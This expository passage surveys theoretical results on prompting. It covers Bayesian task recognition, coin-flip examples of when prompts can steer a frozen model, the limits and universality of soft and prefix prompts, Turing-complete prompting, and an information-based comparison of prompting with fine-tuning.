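By Bayes' rule, the weight on each task is

$$p(\tau \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\text{prompt} \mid \tau)\, p(\tau),$$

where $p(\tau)$, the prior, is how common the task was in training. A prompt can therefore only shift weight among tasks, because training has already settled what the model predicts for each one. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", most of the weight goes to stating nationalities, and GPT-3's likeliest next word is "Polish".

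But a few-shot prompt differs from ordinary text. In a real biography, "German" is more likely to be followed by an occupation than by another person's name, so the joins between examples can count as evidence against the right concept. Xie and colleagues proved that the model's top answer still converges on the best one as the number of examples grows, provided that each example adds more evidence for the right concept than its join takes away. Suppose each example favours the right concept over a rival by a factor of 4, and each join favours the rival by a factor of at most 2. The odds in favour of the right concept then at least double with every example, so ten examples improve them at least a thousandfold.

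The researchers also trained small networks on artificial text with hidden concepts. The networks learned in context, and learned better when given more examples or longer ones. Larger networks did better even when they predicted the training text no more accurately than smaller ones, which the theory does not explain.

The proof assumes that the training text included the prompt's concept, so it describes task recognition. But a task in the training mixture can itself be a way of learning. For example, a model trained on many two-person conversations may have learned the general task of working out who writes in which style. That would explain how LLaMA-2 models could identify the writers of private messages they had not been trained on.

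### When a good prompt exists

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, use the same account to work out when a prompt can make a frozen model as good at a target task as a predictor designed for it. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, such a prompt exists if the target is a single task that had non-zero weight in training. The prompt can be a long enough sample of typical data from that task, because this drives the weight of every other distinguishable task towards zero.

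There are two cases in which no prompt may be good enough:

- **The target is a mixture of tasks.** Typical prompts narrow the model's expectations, and a mixture requires it to keep several possibilities open.
- **The target is substantially new.** Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of a task by the evidence for it, so a task that starts with a weight of zero stays there. A coin with a bias that never came up exactly in training is not new in this sense, because coins with nearly the same bias did come up.

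Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it may be hard to say what counts as substantially new for a large language model, because nobody knows exactly what mixture of tasks its training text contains.

### The coin example

Suppose a model has trained on sequences of coin flips, and that each coin's probability of heads was a random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the ideal prediction is

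$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{1 + h}{2 + h + t}.$$

Without a prompt, the model predicts heads with probability 1/2. We can steer it to predict flips of a coin that lands heads 20% of the time by giving it a prompt with 19 heads and 79 tails, which makes the predicted probability of heads 20/100. Later flips then have little effect, and even ten heads in a row would raise the prediction only to 30/110, or about 0.27.

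Now suppose that half the coins land heads 20% of the time and the other half 80%. After one head, the second kind is four times as likely as the first, so the ideal prediction is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After ten heads, the coin is almost certainly of the second kind, and the prediction settles at 0.80. The frozen model cannot match both numbers:

| Predictor | After one head | After ten heads |
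|---|---|---|
| Ideal for the two kinds of coin | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Frozen model, no prompt | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Frozen model, prompt of 2 heads and 2 tails | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Frozen model, prompt of 10 heads and 10 tails | 0.52 | 0.66 |

A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails makes the model more confident that the coin is fair, but neither kind of coin is fair. The target requires the model's probability distribution over the coin's bias to have two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8. With a uniform prior, any sequence of flips produces a single peak, and longer prompts make it narrower.

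The failure depends on the prior. If the model had trained on only two kinds of coin, with biases of 1/3 and 2/3, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave it assigning them equal probability. Genewein and colleagues also describe a model that reads its prompt as a program stating which mixture to expect. A prompt can steer such a model to any mixture that a program can specify. They call this construction artificial, but language models may come closer to it than coin predictors do, because they can read a sentence stating that a coin is one of two kinds.

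### Soft prompts and fine-tuning on the coin tasks

Genewein and colleagues then trained two small networks on random coins and tried to adapt them to each target. One was a transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most current language models, but with a single attention layer. The other was an LSTM, an older design. The researchers tested all 64 possible prompts of six flips, trained soft prompts of six vectors, and fine-tuned the weights in several ways.

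For the single coin, soft prompts made both networks as accurate as the ideal predictor, but the best prompt of six coin flips did not. Six flips can bring the ideal prediction to 0.125 or 0.25 but not to 0.20, and after them, later flips change the network's predictions too much. A soft prompt of the same length can put the network into internal states that no sequence of flips would produce.

For the two kinds of coin, soft prompts improved the predictions but did not make them optimal, even with 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning made them optimal for both networks, and LoRA did so for the transformer, the only network the researchers tried it on. The Bayesian theory does not strictly cover soft prompts, since they are not sequences the model could have seen in training, but they had the same limit in this experiment.

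The theory fits less well with the finding that soft prompts got an untrained transformer close to optimal on the two kinds of coin, though its accuracy fell quickly on sequences longer than the 50 flips used to train the prompt. An untrained network has no prior over tasks to shift, so the prompt must have worked in some other way. Soft prompts had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, so the explanation probably lies in how transformers process their input.

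### The effect of a prefix on attention

To compute attention for one token, a transformer gives every available token $j$ a score $s_j$ and a value vector $v_j$. Token $j$'s share of attention and the overall result are

$$A_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_r e^{s_r}}, \qquad o = \sum_j A_j v_j.$$

Now put one trained vector in front of the input, with score $s_0$ and value $v$. It takes a share

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0} + \sum_r e^{s_r}},$$

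and since the same sum now appears below every other token's score, each of their shares becomes $(1-\alpha)A_j$. The new result is therefore

$$o' = \sum_j (1-\alpha) A_j v_j + \alpha v = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha v.$$

Wang, Chen and colleagues used this formula to explain why prefix tuning performs worse on long inputs. It also implies that a prefix cannot change the ratios of attention among the other tokens. If a token gives two others 0.75 and 0.25 of its attention, and a prefix then takes half of the total, their shares fall to 0.375 and 0.125, which is still three to one. Fine-tuning can change the attention scores and reverse which token gets more.

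From this, Petrov, Torr and Bibi conclude in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023) that prompts and prefixes can bring out skills a model already has, or combine them for similar new tasks, but cannot teach it a task that needs a new pattern of attention. They argue that the small number of trained values does not explain this limit, because fine-tuning the same number of weights can be enough to learn such a task.

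The result holds exactly only for a single layer. The first layer mixes some of $v$ into each token's vector, and the amount can vary by token. The second layer computes its scores from these altered vectors, so the ratios between its shares of attention can change. A prompt can therefore redirect attention indirectly in every layer after the first, but the frozen weights limit the patterns it can produce. Nobody has shown which patterns a prompt cannot produce in GPT-3, which has 96 layers.

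Petrov and colleagues also compared how many behaviours written and soft prompts can produce. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, a written prompt of one token can produce at most $V$ different behaviours. They constructed a transformer in which a soft prompt of one trained vector can produce any of the $V^V$ ways of assigning a one-token answer to each one-token question. For a vocabulary of ten tokens, that is 10 behaviours against 10 billion. Soft prompts also have an advantage in a real model, LLaMA 7B, though a much smaller one. Trying each of its 32,000 tokens as a prompt gave 24,426 different continuations, while a partial search over single vectors found 46,812.

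### Tasks that no prompt can produce

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that no soft prompt can make a one-layer transformer give the right outputs for certain pairs of examples. The proof uses two inputs that end in the same token. How attention is divided among the prompt's vectors depends only on the token being processed, so the prompt contributes the same vector $v$ to the attention output for both inputs, and only its share $\alpha$ can differ.

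As a simplified case, suppose the layer works with single numbers instead of vectors. When frozen, it produces $o = 1$ for the first input and $o = -1$ for the second, but the task requires 2 and −2. Since $o'$ always lies between $o$ and $v$, the first input needs a $v$ of at least 2 and the second needs one of at most −2. No prompt of any length can supply both. Fine-tuning could solve the problem by doubling the layer's values.

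Wang and colleagues confirmed the theorem on three small data sets of this kind. Lengthening the soft prompt beyond a certain point did not reduce the error, while fine-tuning or a LoRA correction to another part of the layer brought it almost to zero.

They also proved that a one-layer transformer needs a soft prompt of at least $n$ vectors to memorize some sets of $n$ examples. LoRA can memorize $n$ examples with a number of trained values proportional to $n$. Since this number grows at the same rate as the minimum for soft prompts, the two results do not prove that LoRA needs fewer trained values.

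For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues prove only a conditional result. If no layer amplifies differences between its inputs too strongly, the whole network is invertible, which means that two different inputs never produce exactly the same output, even with a soft prompt. This doesn't rule out sorting reviews into two classes, because two slightly different output vectors can still have the same most probable word. The condition is also harder to guarantee when the prompt vectors are larger. When the researchers trained a soft prompt for LLaMA 7B, its vectors kept growing until the training loss levelled off.

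Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, removed the restriction to one layer. They proved that the number of input-output pairs a prompt can reliably make a transformer memorize grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length. They also proved that for any transformer and any limit on the size of the prompt's vectors, there is a number of pairs $K$ beyond which the share of possible answer sets that prompts of any length can produce falls exponentially as pairs are added.

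Both limits concern arbitrary pairs, such as names matched with random telephone numbers. If the pairs follow a rule, such as doubling a number, a short prompt can state the rule instead of listing every pair. These limits therefore matter more when a prompt is used as a database than when it specifies a task.

### Models that a prompt can make do anything

Other theorems reach the opposite conclusion. In the same paper as their impossibility result, Wang and colleagues proved that, for any desired precision, there is a transformer that soft prompts can steer to imitate every function from sequences to sequences whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in input.

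The proof rounds all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of functions, and gives each function its own prompt. It then constructs a network that computes whichever function the prompt identifies. If the input and the output are each one number rounded to ten possible values, there are already 10 billion functions. The network is universal because its weights are constructed in advance to include every function.

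Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) proved in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that prefix tuning can make even a single attention head approximate any continuous function. According to the survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), the number of layers required for functions on whole sequences grows in proportion to sequence length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that changing one component of a constructed eight-layer transformer greatly reduces the prompt length its proof needs.

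The model does not even need special weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, proved that soft prompts can steer a one-layer transformer with random weights to approximate any reasonably smooth function. Each prompt vector stands for one known point $x_i$ and its value $y_i$. Attention then computes approximately

$$f(x) \approx \frac{\sum_i e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2 / 2h^2}\, y_i}{\sum_i e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2 / 2h^2}},$$

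an average of the known values in which nearby points count most. The constant $h$ sets how near they have to be.

This fits the formula $o' = (1-\alpha)o + \alpha v$. With many prompt vectors, $v$ is an average that depends on the question, and Hsu and Lai make $\alpha$ almost 1, so nearly all the answer comes from the prompt. The input is also a single token, so there is no division of attention among input tokens to change. The result may help explain why soft prompts worked so well on Genewein and colleagues' untrained transformer.

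The prompt supplies all the task knowledge here, so the theorem is no evidence that a trained model contains any knowledge. The required prompt can also be extremely long. For functions with a bounded rate of change and $d$ independent inputs, the error bound shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/(2+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of prompt vectors. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes about 32 times as many vectors with one input and a million times as many with ten.

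### Turing completeness

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved an even stronger result about written prompts by constructing one transformer of fixed size that can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. The transformer's weights enable it to run programs written in the prompt, much as a processor runs new software without being rebuilt.

The programs use seven kinds of instruction for reading and writing the symbols 0 and 1 on two imaginary tapes: move left, move right, write 0, write 1, jump if the symbol is 0, jump if it is 1, and halt. This program changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0:

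```
0: if the symbol is 1, go to line 3
1: write 1
2: halt
3: write 0
4: halt
```

The transformer writes out a record of each step, which lets it reconstruct what is on the tapes. This is a form of chain-of-thought reasoning, and the proof depends on it. Transformers of this kind that answer immediately cannot even determine whether strings of arbitrary length contain an odd number of 1s. With written steps, the transformer can simulate $t$ steps of an ordinary Turing machine in at most about $t \log t$ steps.

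The transformer cannot have memorized the answers, since there are infinitely many functions and it has a fixed size. The prompt cannot list the answers either, because it has to work for inputs of every length. So keeping the weights fixed does not in itself limit what a model can compute. Qiu and colleagues chose their transformer's weights so that it could run arbitrary programs, so the theorem does not show that GPT-3's weights can do the same.

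### How the theorems fit together

Some of these theorems state that one fixed model can do every task in a class with the right prompt, and others that every fixed model fails at some task whatever the prompt. They don't contradict each other because they cover different models or prompts. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved the most recent negative results in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*. They showed that, for some sets of questions, no transformer can be made to give every possible set of answers accurately by changing the written prompt. This holds even for prompts much longer than the answers, provided that prompt length grows no faster than a power of the answers' length.

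The theorems make different assumptions:

| Result | Model | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: some pairs of examples are impossible | Any one-layer transformer that meets certain conditions | Soft, any length |
| Meyer and colleagues: memory has a ceiling | Any transformer | Soft, any length, vectors of limited size |
| Yu and colleagues: some sets of answers are impossible | Any transformer of a standard design | Written, limited length |
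| Wang and colleagues: a very large class of functions is possible | Specially built for the desired precision | Soft |
| Petrov and colleagues (2024): every continuous function is possible | One attention head with suitable weights | Prefix, longer for higher precision |
| Hsu and Lai: every reasonably smooth function is possible | One layer with random weights | Soft, longer for higher precision |
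| Qiu and colleagues: everything computable is possible | Specially built, with idealized attention and exact arithmetic | Written, no length limit |

Yu and colleagues explain the apparent conflict by the universality proofs' use of either soft prompts or specially constructed transformers. This explanation is incomplete for Turing completeness, because their own theorem covers every transformer of their design, including specially constructed ones. The form of attention is probably the more important difference. Qiu and colleagues let attention go entirely to the highest-scoring token, so the model can find one instruction in a prompt of any length. In an ordinary transformer, every token gets some attention, and the question's share can shrink towards zero as the prompt gets longer.

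The same dilution underlies two more theorems in the paper. If an answer is long enough compared with the prompt, the prompt hardly changes the model's average accuracy per token. If the prompt is long enough compared with the question and answer, the model gives nearly the same answer to any two questions with the same length and last token. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least with some transformers.

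The theorems guarantee that these problems appear at some prompt length, but that length depends on the model and may be far beyond any real context window. A token whose score is 10 points higher than another's gets $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as much attention, so a few important words can keep a large share of the attention even in a very long text. Llama models classified bank customers' messages well with tens of thousands of tokens of examples in the prompt. The second theorem does not strictly cover that task, because it applies only when the answers are longer than the questions, but the result suggests that a trained model can resist dilution even in long prompts.

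Yu and colleagues also proved that finding the best written prompt of limited length is NP-hard, even for one question. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can find it in every case. This supports the view that a good prompt may exist even when a search fails to find one. The proof concerns the worst case, though, and many practical searches do find good prompts.

Another theorem covers how many labelled examples ensure that a prompt chosen on them will work on new questions. If $T$ is the size of the vocabulary and $L$ the maximum length of the prompt, then with probability $1 - \delta$ the success rate on $N$ examples differs from the true rate by at most

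$$\frac{\sqrt{8L \ln(T+1)} + \sqrt{0.5 \ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

Ensuring a difference of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 180,000 examples for a 20-token prompt with GPT-3's vocabulary. Prompt searches often succeed with a few hundred or fewer. The guarantee requires so many examples because it covers every transformer, every kind of data and every possible prompt up to that length.

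### Information in the prompt and in the weights

The theorems above treat a task as either possible or impossible. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measure how much a set of data helps, whether a frozen model reads it in context or learns it through fine-tuning. Their unit is the bit. If the data raise the probability of the right answer $Q$ from $p_0(Q)$ to $p(Q)$, the gain is $\log_2 \big(p(Q)/p_0(Q)\big)$. They proved that the average gain always divides into three parts:

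$$\text{gain} = \underbrace{I(Q; Z)}_{\text{information stored}} + \underbrace{D_{KL}(P_Q \,\|\, p_0)}_{\text{prior repair}} - \text{decoding loss}.$$

Here $Z$ is what the model retains from the data, either the processed prompt or the new weights, and $I(Q; Z)$ is how much information $Z$ contains about the answer. Prior repair is the benefit of learning how common each answer is ($P_Q$) without learning anything about the particular question. Decoding loss is how much worse the model does because it uses $Z$ badly.

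Suppose a model has to label reviews "foo" or "bar", and the experimenter has tossed a coin to decide which label means "positive". Before seeing any examples, the model gives each label a probability of 0.2 and spreads the rest over other words. After seeing enough examples to determine the rule, it gives the right label 0.8, a gain of $\log_2(0.8/0.2)$, or 2 bits. Learning that the answer is always one of the two labels, each equally likely, adds $\log_2(0.5/0.2)$, or 1.32 bits. Learning which label means "positive" adds 1 bit, and the model loses 0.32 bits by giving the right label only 0.8 when the examples justify certainty.

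Prior repair explains how examples with random labels can still help. They can supply up to 1.32 bits of information by showing which answers are possible, even though they contain no information about the rule.

Prompting and fine-tuning have different limits on how much data they can give a model. A prompt must fit in the context window. At about 15.6 bits per token, GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens holds at most 32,000 bits. Fine-tuning can store only what fits in the parameters it changes. A rank-4 LoRA correction to one of GPT-3's large matrices has about 98,000 parameters, which hold at most 1.6 million bits at 16 bits each. Full fine-tuning has far more space, but the new data share it with what the model learned in pretraining.

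If all the data fit in the context window, a transformer keeps them all, so fine-tuning on the same data can outperform prompting by at most the prompted model's decoding loss, which is the number of bits it loses by using its prompt imperfectly. Chlon and Huang applied this to GPT-2 with four Shakespeare passages that fit in its window. Fine-tuning outperformed prompting by 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token, so GPT-2's decoding loss was at least that large.

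Researchers trained a small transformer to learn simple numerical relationships from examples and limited its context window to the last 8 or 16 examples. When all the examples fit in the window, prompting beat fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per query. Prompting stopped improving once the window was full, but the gain from fine-tuning rose from 0.9 bits with 32 examples to 10.7 with 1,024, close to the limit of 11.5 for any method. Fine-tuning overtook prompting at 128 examples with the 8-example window and at 256 with the 16-example window.

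### Assumptions that real models fail to meet

Real language models are not ideal Bayesian predictors, because their training data and capacity are limited and training does not find the best possible weights. An ideal learner that treated the examples in a prompt as independent would ignore their order, but order affected the answers of both GPT-3 and LLaMA-2. Part of this sensitivity may come from how unusual few-shot prompts are rather than from bad inference, because Xie and colleagues' small networks were sensitive to order too.

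Genewein and colleagues expect models to approach the Bayesian ideal as they improve. If they do, both the theory's guarantees and its limits would apply more closely to better-trained models. But the limits on mixtures come from coin predictors, and a broader training mixture could remove some of those limits. Genewein and colleagues show that an idealized predictor that gives some weight to every possible program can be prompted to approximate any computable pattern of data. The prompt may have to be very long, and it is an open question whether a short one would be enough.

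The theorems about attention differ from real models in other ways. The strongest impossibility result for soft prompts applies to one layer, and Wang and colleagues leave extending it to several layers for future work. The proofs of what prompts can do have gaps too, because real models use rounded arithmetic and, unlike the Turing-complete transformer, do not give all their attention to one token. Most universality proofs also depend on particular weights, which training may not find. Proofs that use random weights avoid this problem but require soft prompts, which users of most commercial models cannot supply.

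The information law holds for any model, but it divides the gain into three parts that all depend on the true probabilities of the data, which nobody knows for ordinary text. Chlon and Huang could calculate the ceilings only for data they had designed themselves. On that data, the ceilings settled 25 of the small transformer's comparisons, and all 25 results agreed with the measured winner. For GPT-2, they had to compare prompting and fine-tuning on new text.
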